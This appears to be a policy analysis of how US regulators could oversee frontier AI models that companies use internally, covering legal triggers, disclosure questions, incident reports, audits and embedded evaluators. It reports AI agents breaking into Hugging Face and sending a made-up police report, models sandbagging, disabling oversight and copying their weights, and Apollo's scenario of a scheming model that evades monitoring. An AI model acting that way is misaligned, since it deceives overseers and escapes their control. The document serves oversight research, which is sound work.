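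Finally, Congress could limit how officials use the power. In questions published by the Office of Senator Schiff, five senators asked about changes that officials might informally tell a company to make to a model under threat of export controls, and about how the government records such demands. The Center for American Progress wants any restriction on a model to be disclosed and open to challenge in court. Anthropic, responding to the June letter, said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear", as quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). All three were mainly concerned with restrictions on models, and a mistaken restriction does more damage to a company than a mistaken request for information.

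If the government only wanted information, an executive order would get it faster than a new law. The Commerce Department began collecting reports about three months after Biden signed his order. Under the FRONTIER Act, the largest companies might not have to hire a verifier until about 18 months after the bill became law.

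## At what point should a model come under the rules?

Any law on unreleased models needs a trigger, the condition that brings a model or a company under the law. Existing laws and proposals use five triggers: a planned release, the compute used in training, a measured capability, internal use for certain purposes, and the size of the company. Many combine two or more of these.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a group of experts wrote at Governor Newsom's request, compares the facts that could bring a model under the rules by how early they can be known, how easy they are to measure, and whether outsiders can check them. Outside checks matter most for an unreleased model, because the company may be the only one able to measure anything about it.

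### Planned release

A launch is easy to define, and a company can't easily hide one. The company usually knows the date in advance, so officials can count back from it. For example, Executive Order 14409, as printed in the Federal Register, provides for an access period of up to 30 days before a planned release to partners.

A trigger based on a company's plan to release a model misses every model that the company keeps for itself. It can also miss weeks of staff use before a model goes on sale. A company only has to avoid planning a release to stay outside the rules. It could also keep a large model in-house and sell a smaller one distilled from it, so that officials would review only the smaller model. If a company said it was undecided, officials would struggle to prove that it already had a plan.

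### Training compute

Compute is the earliest of the five triggers, because a developer estimates it for its own budget before training starts. Outsiders can also partly check it. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) points out that the largest training runs need scarce chips and a lot of electricity, which regulators can track. The size of a run has also roughly predicted what the model can do. A threshold such as 10^26 operations can therefore cover a model before it exists, whatever the company plans to do with it.

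But compute has become a poorer guide to a model's ability. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the example of o1-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2024. It probably took well under 10^26 operations to train, yet it could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Computing also gets cheaper, so a fixed threshold gradually covers more models that are far from the frontier.

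A developer can also stay below the threshold on purpose. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, describe four ways to do it:

- train a model to just under the threshold and improve it by fine-tuning, if the law does not count the extra training;
- distil a larger model or reuse one, which may cut the compute needed by up to ten times;
- enlarge an existing model instead of starting again, which may save 20–76%;
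- let the model work longer on each answer, where 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute per answer may save about 99% of the training compute.

These are rough estimates from experiments designed for other purposes. The last method is the hardest to legislate against. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared compute thresholds in the EU, the United States and Britain and found that none counted the compute a model uses to produce answers.

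Pistillo and Villalobos suggested counting fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, which would still leave a gap. A company could train a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and fine-tune it with another 1.3 × 10^25, for a total of 1.03 × 10^26. None of the fine-tuning would count, because it would be only 14.4% of the original compute. The FRONTIER Act avoids this problem by counting all later fine-tuning.

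Even then, someone has to decide what counts as training. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include the compute used to generate artificial training data or to repeat a failed run. Two states could answer differently, so the law might cover a model in one state but not the other. Both *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* and Ansari conclude that compute works best as a first filter for finding models that deserve a closer look.

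### Measured capability

A test score comes closest to measuring the abilities that worry officials. A threshold for hacking ability covers both small and large models, whether or not the company plans to release them. The order defines covered frontier models this way, although the government's period of access still depends on a planned release.

A trigger based on capability test scores cannot apply until there is a model to test, and results from a model still in training may be unreliable. A test also covers only the dangers its designers had in mind. A company can stay outside the rules by not running the test, or by giving the model too little time or too few tools to do well. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that a capability trigger would give developers a reason not to look for dangerous properties. Requiring companies to test on a fixed schedule would reduce this incentive, but the law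 would then need another trigger to determine which companies must do so.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the director of the NSA both set the classified threshold and decide which models meet it. It recommends using federally funded research centres as outside assessors. A classified threshold can work in a voluntary scheme, because a company that is unsure can ask. In a compulsory scheme, it would be unfair to punish a company for not reporting a model when it could not have known that the rule applied.

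### Internal use for certain purposes

A law could instead cover any model that staff use for specified work, such as writing production code, running AI research, generating training data or monitoring other models. It would apply to a publicly released model that the company uses internally with its safeguards off, and to a small model used for important work. It would also cover the automation of AI R&D, which a test of cyber capabilities does not measure.

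A law that applied only when developers put a model to certain important uses might not have covered OpenAI's prototype, whose agents were taking a test when they broke into Hugging Face. It would also miss a model that sits unused on a server, where someone could still steal it. Legislators would have to list the important uses in advance, and Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that they could foresee them. They give the example of a developer that uses a powerful model to trade on financial markets, which a law that listed only coding and research would not cover.

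A company could avoid this trigger by calling the work an experiment, and officials would have trouble proving otherwise without access to its records.

### The size of the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the company as a whole. Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. Ball wrote the paper before he joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy.

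Under this approach, every model that the company trains, stores or uses comes under the rules, and nobody has to decide when an altered model becomes a new one. The rules can also cover risks that don't come from any one model, such as poor protection of research secrets. The threshold would need updating less often, because companies change more slowly than models and the paper counts only five to ten American firms at the frontier.

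The main weakness of a threshold based on company size is that it can miss a small company with a dangerous model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* cites the Chinese developer DeepSeek as evidence that small organisations can build influential models, and it warns against conventional measures of size such as headcount. A threshold based on AI spending answers part of this criticism because it excludes large firms that are only trying out AI, but it would still miss a company that built a capable model with little money.

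A developer might also split its research among subsidiaries so that none of them reached $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious in such a small industry. This is convincing for the largest developers, which are well known. But officials can use size only to decide which company to watch, and they still need another rule to decide which of its models to examine first.

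### An invented company with five models

A hypothetical company spends $2 billion a year on AI research and has five models. The law sets a capability threshold of 65 on a benchmark and a compute threshold of 10^26 operations.

- The public model scores 60. The company trained it with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, and customers use it.
- The partner-only model scores 70. The company distilled it from a larger model with 4 × 10^25 operations, and only trusted partners use it.
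- The research agent scores 78. Its training took 3 × 10^26 operations. Staff use it to run AI experiments, and the company doesn't plan to release it.
- The fine-tuned copy scores 77. One team adapted the research agent, with very little extra training, to produce training data for the next model.
- The unfinished checkpoint, a copy saved partway through training, scores 80. Its training has taken 2 × 10^26 operations so far. Only testers have run it, and the company has not decided whether to release the finished model.

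| Model and score | Planned release | Compute above 10^26 | Score of 65 or more | Internal use for AI research | Company spends over $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public model, 60 | Yes, before launch | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Partner-only model, 70 | Yes, before partners get it | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Research agent, 78 | No | Yes | Yes, once tested | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tuned copy, 77 | No | Only if the original's training counts | Yes, once tested | Yes | Yes |
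| Unfinished checkpoint, 80 | Not unless the company plans a release | Yes | Yes, once tested | Not yet | Yes |

The release trigger does not cover the three strongest models. The compute trigger covers the weakest model but not the partner-only model, which scores ten points higher. The capability threshold gives the intended result for all five, as long as someone tests the three internal models. The size trigger covers all five, including the public model, which officials can already examine.

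### How the order of testing changes the result

The America First Policy Institute would require disclosure of any model that performs "at or above" the company's best on the order's cyber tests. In the invented company, the result depends on which model the staff test first. If they have already tested the public and partner-only models, the best score so far is 70.

| Order of testing | Research agent, 78 | Fine-tuned copy, 77 | Unfinished checkpoint, 80 |
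|---|---|---|---|
| Agent, copy, checkpoint | Disclose | Missed | Disclose |
| Copy, agent, checkpoint | Disclose | Disclose | Disclose |
| Checkpoint, agent, copy | Missed | Missed | Disclose |

A company that wanted to disclose as little as possible would test the checkpoint first. Officials would then know how capable its best model was, which is the institute's main aim. But they wouldn't learn about the two models staff were using for research.

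The copy that scores 77 is the more awkward case, because the institute's trigger was meant to stop companies from avoiding disclosure by slightly altering a model. If the company tests the original first, an alteration that lowers the score by one point is enough to avoid disclosure. A one-point gap may not reflect a real difference between the models, since a model's score can vary between attempts at the same test.

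The rule could also apply far too often. If the company kept training the checkpoint and later copies scored 81, 82 and 84, each would set a new record and require another disclosure. A developer that saves and tests a copy every day might have to send officials dozens of notices about a single training run. A developer that tested only the finished model would send one notice, but much later.

Two of the institute's options may allow a better result because they compare a model with the best "otherwise available within the company". If a checkpoint that only testers can run is not "available", the research agent would still require disclosure even if staff tested it last. The copy would still not require disclosure if it came after the agent.

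Lawmakers could fix most of this by requiring companies to disclose every model that scores at least 65, regardless of the order of testing. To limit the number of reports, lawmakers could accept one for each training run and its copies, and require an update only when the score rises by a set amount, such as five points.

### Where four sets of rules fall short

Kwon and Casper looked for similar weaknesses in actual legal texts. They compared the EU's AI Act and its code of practice, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, all as they stood in January 2026. They read the definitions, exemptions and reporting duties in each to see how a system that never leaves the company might escape them. They did not study what companies had done, so their findings show where the rules are weak but not how often companies exploit those weaknesses.

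They found three gaps. The scope of the rules is often unclear, because the texts use terms such as "research" and "deploy" that don't fit a model doing real work inside a laboratory. Assessments go out of date, because a company can keep changing an internal system without issuing a new version. And officials lack information, because an internal system has no customers or outside researchers who might notice a problem.

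The Hawley–Blumenthal bill's fine of at least $1 million a day also applies to a developer that refuses to take part in the testing programme, so their claim that the bill has no means of enforcement against a purely internal system is too strong. They are right, though, that officials must first know whom to ask.

Kwon and Casper set out several remedies and do not choose between them.

| Remedy | Gap it addresses | Main drawback |
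|---|---|---|
| Apply the rules to systems that do important work, reach sensitive infrastructure or run with fewer safeguards | Unclear scope | Officials must rely on what the company reports |
| Apply the rules once a model has used a set total of compute to produce answers | Unclear scope | Easier to verify, but may not match the risk |
| Reassess after a new capability, a new use or a pattern of incidents | Outdated assessments | Companies may train models to pass, and the criteria need updating |
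| Require continuous records, inspections or automated monitoring | Outdated assessments | Costly, and needs expert inspectors |
| Require confidential reports that include test data and methods | Lack of information | The government needs secure facilities and expert staff |
| Impose large fines, personal liability for executives or limits on releases | Weak incentives to comply | Someone has to detect the violation first |

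The total-compute remedy deserves more attention than Congress has given it. The rules would apply automatically once staff had used a model heavily, whatever the company called the work. The threshold would have to be low, though, because a few agents can do a lot of damage before a model has used much compute.

### How often to retest a changing model

Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January, then fine-tunes and connects to new tools every day in February. By March the system may be able to do much more, but if the company treats each change as minor, it doesn't have to disclose anything until its next quarterly report, which only has to be a summary. In California and New York, developers set their own criteria for when they have modified a model enough to require new disclosures. The European code also relies on the developer's judgement.

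A better rule would measure the total change since the last test. Ten rounds of fine-tuning that each use 2% of the original training compute may each look minor, but together they use 20%. Measuring compute alone would not be enough. Pistillo and Villalobos show that fine-tuning with less than 10% of the original compute can greatly improve a model at a narrow task such as mathematics, and the same could be true of hacking. A model can also become more dangerous without any training if staff give it new passwords or tools.

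This suggests a mixed schedule. A short automated test could follow each substantial round of training, and a full assessment could follow a jump in the test score or a major new permission. A quarterly deadline would cover gradual changes that trigger neither the test nor the assessment.

Fine-tuned copies complicate the schedule, because staff can turn one model into dozens of different versions. Fully testing every version might not be worth the effort. One report could reasonably cover a group of copies if none has weaker safeguards or wider access than the version the company tested. Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid counting models. They suggest that a company report at regular intervals on any major new capability it has found in any of its systems, and report major decisions in between.

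### Does brief research use count?

SB 53 and the RAISE Act leave open what it means to use a model "extensively" inside a company. Kwon and Casper note that the word could refer to how long or how much employees use a model, how closely they connect it to other systems, or how much they rely on its work.

How long a model has been used is a poor guide to its danger, although an hour of use by two researchers is usually too little to regulate. Few people at OpenAI used the prototype, and its agents were in Hugging Face's systems for at most three days. The damage that Anthropic feared from Claude Mythos Preview could have happened on the first day of staff use.

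A model's access to other systems matters more. A brief experiment on an isolated computer could remain exempt, while the same experiment with internet access or company passwords would come under the rules from the start. The exemption would have to depend on whether the isolation actually worked, since both OpenAI and Anthropic believed that their test environments had no open connection to the internet. If a model got out, the exemption would end and the company would have to report what had happened.

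### Finding a company that has released nothing

Officials can't apply any trigger to a company they don't know about. Kwon and Casper explain that officials need information to show that a law covers a company, but the law may let them demand information only from companies it covers.

A serious competitor is hard to hide completely. Officials already know that Safe Superintelligence exists, but they need to know whether it has a model worth reviewing. A spending trigger would require the company to tell them once it spent, or planned to spend, $1 billion in a year. Smaller laboratories could stay below that level. The 29 new research companies that Singh counted raised an average of about $800 million each over two years.

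The companies that supply computing power could help to find the rest. Ansari describes proposals to make cloud providers verify their customers' identities, as banks must, and keep records of large training runs. These rules would work best for a laboratory that rents thousands of chips for months. They would not help with a company that owns its data centre, unless the law also required owners of large clusters to register. They would also reveal less about a company that trains a modest model and uses most of its compute to run it, because the provider would see only small jobs.

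A more direct approach would be to require a developer to register when it starts a training run above the compute threshold or when its spending passes a set amount, whichever comes first. Some companies might ignore this requirement, and regulators might then find out only from an employee or supplier. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* says that many companies did nothing to comply with an earlier AI policy in New York that let them decide whether it covered them. A register therefore needs an independent check, such as a comparison with chip sales or cloud records.

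### Should early research be exempt?

There are good reasons to leave early research alone. Many experiments fail, and a half-trained model may change so quickly that test results soon become useless. Kwon and Casper acknowledge that broad rules could burden legitimate research and discourage useful experiments. Some safety researchers deliberately train models to misbehave in order to study them, and a rule that treated every such model as a threat would slow work that could protect the public. Young companies would also find the paperwork hardest, and the government has few experts to read it.

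The main reply is that danger can begin during training. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect that if models develop dangerous tendencies, such as deceiving their developers, they will probably do so during training. OpenAI's case gives this view some support, because an agent in training left its first note for other agents in May, two months before the break-in. A general exemption would also be easy to abuse, because frontier laboratories mostly do research and could describe almost any internal use as research.

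Both sides have a point, and lawmakers can address many of their concerns by starting different duties at different times. Telling officials that a large training run has begun takes little effort, and protecting the weights and reporting serious incidents also make sense from the first day. A full test could wait until the model reached a capability threshold or staff began to rely on it. Experiments below the compute threshold could remain exempt from everything except incident reports.

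## What would regulators need to know about a model used only inside a company?

Regulators would need to know which models a company's staff are using, what those models can do, which systems they can reach, who checks the models' work and what has gone wrong. Officials can find this out by asking the company or sending someone to look. The table lists ways to do this, from least to most intrusive.

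| Form of visibility | What outsiders can learn | What they must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | That a model exists, and perhaps how much compute its training took | What the model can do and how staff use it |
| Periodic report | Test scores, uses and safeguards, and how they change | That the report is accurate and covers every model |
| Incident report | What went wrong in the cases the company noticed | That it missed nothing and left nothing out |
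| Outside audit | Whether the company's records support its claims | That the records are complete |
| Direct testing | How the model behaves in the officials' own tests | That it behaves the same way at work, and that the company has no stronger model |
| Evaluators inside the company | How staff train, use and monitor the model | Everything outside the agreed scope |

The less intrusive forms remain useful even when officials also have the more intrusive ones. If a company has given notice of three large training runs but its next report covers only two models, officials know to ask about the third.

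### Fifteen questions for companies

State laws already require summaries of the risks from internal use, but they don't specify what the summaries must contain. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, by Jacob Charnock and three co-authors at MATS Research, proposes 15 questions in four categories.

| Category | What the company would report |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models are related to public ones; scores on a few benchmarks of AI research; the share of internal computing that goes to running them; large differences from public models in areas such as hacking |
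| Usage | What tasks the models do; how long they work without human steering; what share of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews, and how |
| Safety mitigations | Monitoring and other safeguards; how the company has tried to defeat them; scores on tests of misalignment and of how easily people can monitor the model |
| Governance | Forbidden uses; rules and reporting channels for staff; which worrying behaviours the company watches for, and its planned response; how it reviews its practices; roughly how many employees have access, and how senior they are |

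The answers on capabilities would show how far a company's internal models are ahead of its public ones. If a growing share of computing power went to internal models, that could also mean AI was doing more of the research. But disclosure might alert competitors to a new model long before its release, or lead them to speed up their own research. Charnock and colleagues would let companies give regulators the details first and publish them later, or publish only broad summaries. Companies would run benchmarks after each major update or every 90 days, whichever came sooner. The two suggested benchmarks, RE-Bench for AI research and SWE-Bench Pro for software engineering, may soon be too easy to show which of the best models is stronger.

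Information about how a company uses the model would show how much damage a mistake could do. A model that works alone for days on the code that trains its successor is riskier than one that suggests edits to a programmer. Companies may worry about exposing trade secrets or attracting criticism, so the public would get a general summary and trusted outsiders would get the details. The paper concedes that regulators could still find a practice worrying even if the details were confidential, but they would want the report largely to identify such practices.

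Details of a company's safeguards could help an attacker, or the model itself, evade them. Charnock and colleagues therefore distinguish safeguards such as monitors from the training that shapes a model's behaviour, which can generally be described without revealing a specific weakness. Companies could describe their safeguards publicly in general terms and send the sensitive details to trusted outsiders through secure channels. Sharing these details can also help the company. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses.

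Information about governance, such as who has access to a model, would help officials judge the insider risk that worries the America First Policy Institute. But a company that must report its own failings may stop looking for them, or may defend its weak rules by pointing to a competitor's weaker ones. Confidential reviews could make companies less reluctant to look for failings. The paper has no specific remedy for companies that justify weak rules by comparing themselves with competitors.

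Companies would report at least every 90 days, and sooner if their use of internal models changed significantly. Charnock and colleagues prefer a separate report to a section in a system card, because a company publishes a system card only when it has a new model to describe. If 15 answers are too many, they would start with four:

- which worrying behaviours the company monitors, and how it plans to respond;
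- how its internal models' capabilities differ from those of its public models;
- what safeguards apply to the internal models;
- what share of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews, and how.

Regulators should also ask for a list of the models used internally, because without one they can't tell whether a report has left a model out. Charnock and colleagues considered asking how many internal deployments were active and for how long, but gave this a lower priority. The list would add little work, since they expect companies to draw up an inventory anyway.

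The questions cover only models that do "privileged tasks" such as AI research. A company might therefore leave out a model it is still testing, such as the prototype OpenAI was testing in July.

Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders can't easily verify a report without access to the models and the systems around them. They think companies have little incentive to mislead, because California's law makes them publish a safety framework that officials can later use against them. This seems optimistic, because a framework describes procedures in general terms, and officials could rarely use it to show that a company had reported a false test score or left out a model.

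### Reports on AI that builds AI

DiMolfetta's *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (26 October 2026) covers a framework from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, that would give the federal government a closer look at the part AI plays in developing new models. ARI's August blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), already included such a disclosure requirement, though its terms may differ from the framework's.

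The August blueprint covers companies that have begun training a model with at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. It has no revenue test, so it could cover a company like Safe Superintelligence. Unlike the bills in Congress, it also counts internal use as deployment.

ARI borrowed its timetable from the SEC's rules for listed companies. Each developer would report every quarter on how far it had automated its research, and would report any major change within four business days of discovering it.

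The reports would be based mainly on figures that an examiner can verify. For example, an examiner could check the company's computer logs to confirm the share of compute devoted to autonomous work in each category of research. Companies' own estimates, such as how many hours of a researcher's work the AI had done, would only supplement these figures.

Companies would also report what share of the AI's output a human examines, and whether the review meets ARI's test of meaningful oversight:

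- people can and do intervene before the AI's work enters the wider research process;
- the amount and speed of the work leave time to assess each action;
- reviewers have enough information to judge whether the system is safe;
- the rules give people real control over the AI's decisions.

This improves on a simple percentage, because an employee who approves a thousand changes a day without reading them produces a review rate of 100%.

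The reports would be confidential, but summaries covering only safety, evaluation and oversight would be public. A company would face penalties for knowingly false statements or missing records, but not for a truthful disclosure alone. That protection should make companies less afraid to look for problems. If a report raised concerns, the regulator could examine the company's records or send an accredited verifier to do so.

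Officials could use the figures to decide when to intervene. The Institute for Progress (IFP) proposes thresholds for automated research that is likely to pose severe risks. A company that crossed one would have incentives to move computing power and staff to other work, such as new applications for customers. This policy would not work without figures like those ARI wants.

### Incidents and near misses

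A quarterly report is too slow for an emergency. According to TRT Haber's *Anthropic'in yapay zekası sahte cinayet ihbarında bulundu*, Anthropic disclosed in the autumn that one of its models had sent a made-up murder report to the Philadelphia police, and the company told the police more than two months after the model sent it. In October, days after the disclosure, the White House task force issued an instruction to report such incidents at once.

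On 16 October NIST, the NSA and CISA published voluntary guidance that defines control incidents and near misses. As National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains, a control incident occurs when an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise its operator's limits or oversight. A near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Neither definition requires an injury, unlike much of California's. OpenAI's agents reached the internet without permission in late May, which would probably count as at least a near miss.

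Even with a good definition, officials hear only about incidents that a company has noticed and chosen to report. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. No court has yet ruled on the allegation. A lawsuit can give the state access to internal records that the quarterly summaries leave out, but usually only after something has gone wrong.

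### What audits and tests add

An auditor can compare a company's report with the records behind it. ARI distinguishes between checking whether a company follows its safety framework and judging whether the framework is good enough. The government would do both at first, because ARI sees no healthy market of private verifiers yet. Accredited private verifiers could eventually help check compliance, but the government would always judge the frameworks itself. The FRONTIER Act would rely on private verifiers much sooner.

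ARI would combine model tests with a standing team of examiners, similar to the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks. A test can reveal that a model has crossed a danger threshold and the company has not responded. If the company never ran the test, an examiner can discover that.

Direct testing can also uncover behaviour that nobody would think to ask about. TRT Haber reported that in a British government test, Mythos 5 created false identities, contacted real people and tried to insert malicious code into a widely used software project. But a model may behave differently if it recognises a test, so Charnock and colleagues want companies to report on their models' ability to recognise tests. A company might also submit a weaker model for testing than its best one.

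In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI voluntarily let METR examine the strongest models they were using internally. Charnock and colleagues note that this was the first assessment of the risks of internal use to span several companies.

### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman called for the industry to pace the development of powerful models, and committed their companies to independent evaluators. ARI welcomed this and urged the federal government to make it enforceable. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Anthropic had promised embedded evaluators with "employee-level access" and that Altman promised the same. With that access, an evaluator could read internal messages, question employees and perhaps notice a model that no report had mentioned.

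OpenAI had tried a limited version from 21 July to 11 August, when METR and Redwood Research each sent a researcher to examine the company's system for monitoring agents. This review was separate from their investigation of the break-in. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff, but OpenAI's staff accompanied them and the researchers' work devices never left the building.

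The researchers found several new weaknesses. OpenAI said it had repaired all those that affected its production safeguards, but the researchers had not verified the repairs. OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public received only a broad summary, from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information, and the researchers could not independently disclose what it had removed. A regulator who read only the summary would therefore rely partly on OpenAI's judgement of what was sensitive.

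On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, described by ITPro:

- Apollo Research will study whether selected models, including unreleased ones, could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour.
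- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of on-site work on how well those tests catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended).
- Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and will publish what it finds.

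The four groups have less access than Altman promised. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If Apollo is approached by an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. That could deter someone who wants to report a problem in confidence.

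OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees. Companies reasonably worry that evaluators could take secrets to rivals, and the protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Mowshowitz was glad to see credible groups doing valuable work voluntarily, but concluded that OpenAI had not met Altman's pledge. His conclusion is fair, because an employee who could speak only to approved colleagues would struggle to do most jobs. Anthropic made its pledge first, but OpenAI's arrangements were better documented by late November.

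### Who should receive the information

In June, Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to the National Cyber Director and the White House science adviser to object to a reported instruction that CAISI stop publishing its findings on frontier models (Budd, 2026). He cited an article in *The Wall Street Journal*. Budd supported the NSA's role under Executive Order 14409 but argued that open findings help researchers and companies. He gave the example of CAISI's work on security flaws in models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which had helped American businesses avoid unsafe products. He asked the officials to let CAISI work alongside other agencies and publish its research "to the extent possible".

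Budd's argument is strongest for models that people can already use. Publishing an evaluation of an undisclosed model would reveal that the model exists, and might alert thieves that it is worth stealing. CAISI could still publish its methods and combined results from several companies. By October the administration had renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and the center had written the incident guidance with the NSA and CISA. Budd wanted this kind of cooperation, although the guidance contains practices rather than test results.

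Security agencies are the natural recipients of findings about hacking, because they can warn defenders and help fix weaknesses. But the order lets the NSA director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers, as Budd noted. If the NSA were the only recipient, civilian officials might never learn what it knew. *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, from the Federation of American Scientists, instead proposes making the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security a clearinghouse that would receive companies' reports on dangerous capabilities, sort them and pass them on.

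Congress needs enough information to write laws and to check how officials use their powers. Under the proposed AI Incident Reporting Act, the Commerce Department would notify congressional leaders and the relevant committees after receiving a report of a serious incident, according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026). Under ARI's blueprint, officials would also publish a yearly report combining the companies' figures.

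The public needs technical details less than regulators do, but it has a strong claim to know the rules. Gold (2026) reports in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that more than two dozen groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish its testing framework. De Mooy points out that export rules for encryption long included public technical thresholds while officials kept their assessment methods secret. Officials could likewise publish the threshold for reviewing an AI model without publishing the test questions.

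A single civilian office should receive the full reports. It could send findings on hacking to the NSA, brief congressional committees in confidence and publish combined figures. Sending them all to several agencies would make leaks more likely and leave nobody clearly responsible for reading the reports.

### A specimen quarterly report

The fictional report below comes from the invented company in the discussion of legal triggers, which has five models. Staff use an unreleased research agent and a fine-tuned copy of it. The company's strongest model is an unfinished checkpoint that scores 80, and only testers have run it.

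| Item | Company's entry (invented) | What a regulator could conclude | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models in use | One unreleased model family | Staff use a model the public can't | How many copies exist, and that a stronger checkpoint exists |
| Benchmark score | 78, against 60 for the public model | The internal model is well ahead | Whether better tools would have raised the score |
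| Share of internal computing | 40%, up from 25% last quarter | The company relies on the model more | How much computing that is |
| Typical time without human steering | 6 hours | The model works alone for most of a working day | The longest time it has worked alone |
| Changes to training code | Experts reviewed 90% of 12,000 | 1,200 changes had no expert review | How carefully the experts read the rest |
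| Monitoring | Covers 95% of agent activity | 5% has no monitoring | What the agents do in that 5% |
| Incidents | None | The company reports none | Whether any happened |

Every entry could be true and still mislead. If the company's total internal computing had doubled from 100 units to 200, the amount used by the unreleased model would have more than tripled, from 25 units to 80, while its share rose only from 25 percent to 40 percent.

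The figure for expert review has a similar weakness, because the company would report 90% whether ten reviewers or two had checked the 10,800 changes. Over 65 working days, ten reviewers would each handle about 17 changes a day, with nearly half an hour for each change, while two would each handle 83 a day, with less than six minutes for each.

The unmonitored 5% could include the most dangerous work, just as OpenAI's monitoring did not cover its hacking tests. An answer of "none" is also weak evidence, since Anthropic could have given it in good faith before searching its records in July.

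The regulator should ask for a list of every model and copy, including those still in testing. It should also ask how many people review the code, what the monitors miss, and when the company last searched its records for incidents. An auditor could check most of the answers against the company's logs if the law required the company to keep them.

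## Is government sight of unreleased models worth its costs?

Supporters of oversight mostly worry about what could happen inside an AI company while nobody outside is watching, while opponents mostly worry about what the government would do, or fail to do, with the information. Many of the published objections concern reviews that can delay a release, so they apply less to a rule that only requires a company to report.

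### A model that hides its aims

*AI Behind Closed Doors*, by Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, makes the most detailed case for oversight. In one of its two scenarios, a company loses control of a model that it uses for AI research. The model is "scheming", meaning that it pursues aims its developers did not intend and hides this from them. The scenario develops in four steps:

1. The company gives the model the broad goal of improving AI research. The model does well, for instance by cutting the cost of training to a third, so staff give it more resources and let it work more independently.
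2. Ethics reviews, legal questions and employees who try to change its goal slow the model down. It gets better results when it works around them.
3. Training rewards those results, so the model regularly works around people. It may copy itself, tamper with monitoring or sabotage safety research that could expose it.
4. The model helps to build its successors and influences what they do. By the time staff notice, copies may be running throughout the company, and staff may be unable to regain control.

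This is a thought experiment, but Stix and colleagues cite tests in which models added subtle mistakes to their answers, tried to disable oversight, or tried to copy what they believed were their own weights to another server. The tests show that models can take some of these steps in an artificial setting, but not that a model would keep up a hidden plan for months. Outside reviewers traced the July break-in at Hugging Face mainly to a test score, so it isn't evidence of such a plan either.

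Reports to the government would be weak protection against this scenario. A scheming model might deliberately do badly on a test, a tactic called sandbagging, and the company would then report a false score in good faith. Officials would also need to know how the company looks for scheming and what would limit the damage if the company missed it.

### A few people with a secret advantage

The other scenario can happen even if the model is obedient. A company automates its research and quickly improves its models through better software. Because it doesn't buy an unusual amount of hardware, outsiders see no warning signs. An executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to the best model and gradually start to use it for their own purposes.

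With the model's help, this small group could run propaganda campaigns, plan complex schemes and break into computer systems. A coup normally needs many people, any of whom might refuse or reveal the plot, but AI could do much of their work. If the armed forces relied on the company's models, the group might overthrow an elected government by exploiting loyalties hidden in those models or by hacking automated military systems.

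There is no known case of this, and it would require models that outperform top human experts in fields such as persuasion and military command. The point about warning signs is easier to accept, because officials who track only chips and electricity could miss a sudden gain in capability from software. But officials with privileged access to a model that capable could misuse it in the same way. Sharing information with the government reduces this risk only if other institutions can restrain the government.

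### What Apollo's researchers recommend

Stix and colleagues recommend several layers of protection, because any one of them might fail:

- Test models for scheming before staff use them, and set limits on use that depend on the results.
- Give each employee, and each AI system, only the access they need.
- Create an internal board to decide on internal use and a technical team to monitor it.
- Give selected staff and government agencies a system card before internal use begins, along with the rules on use and the test results.
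- Prepare emergency plans with the government.

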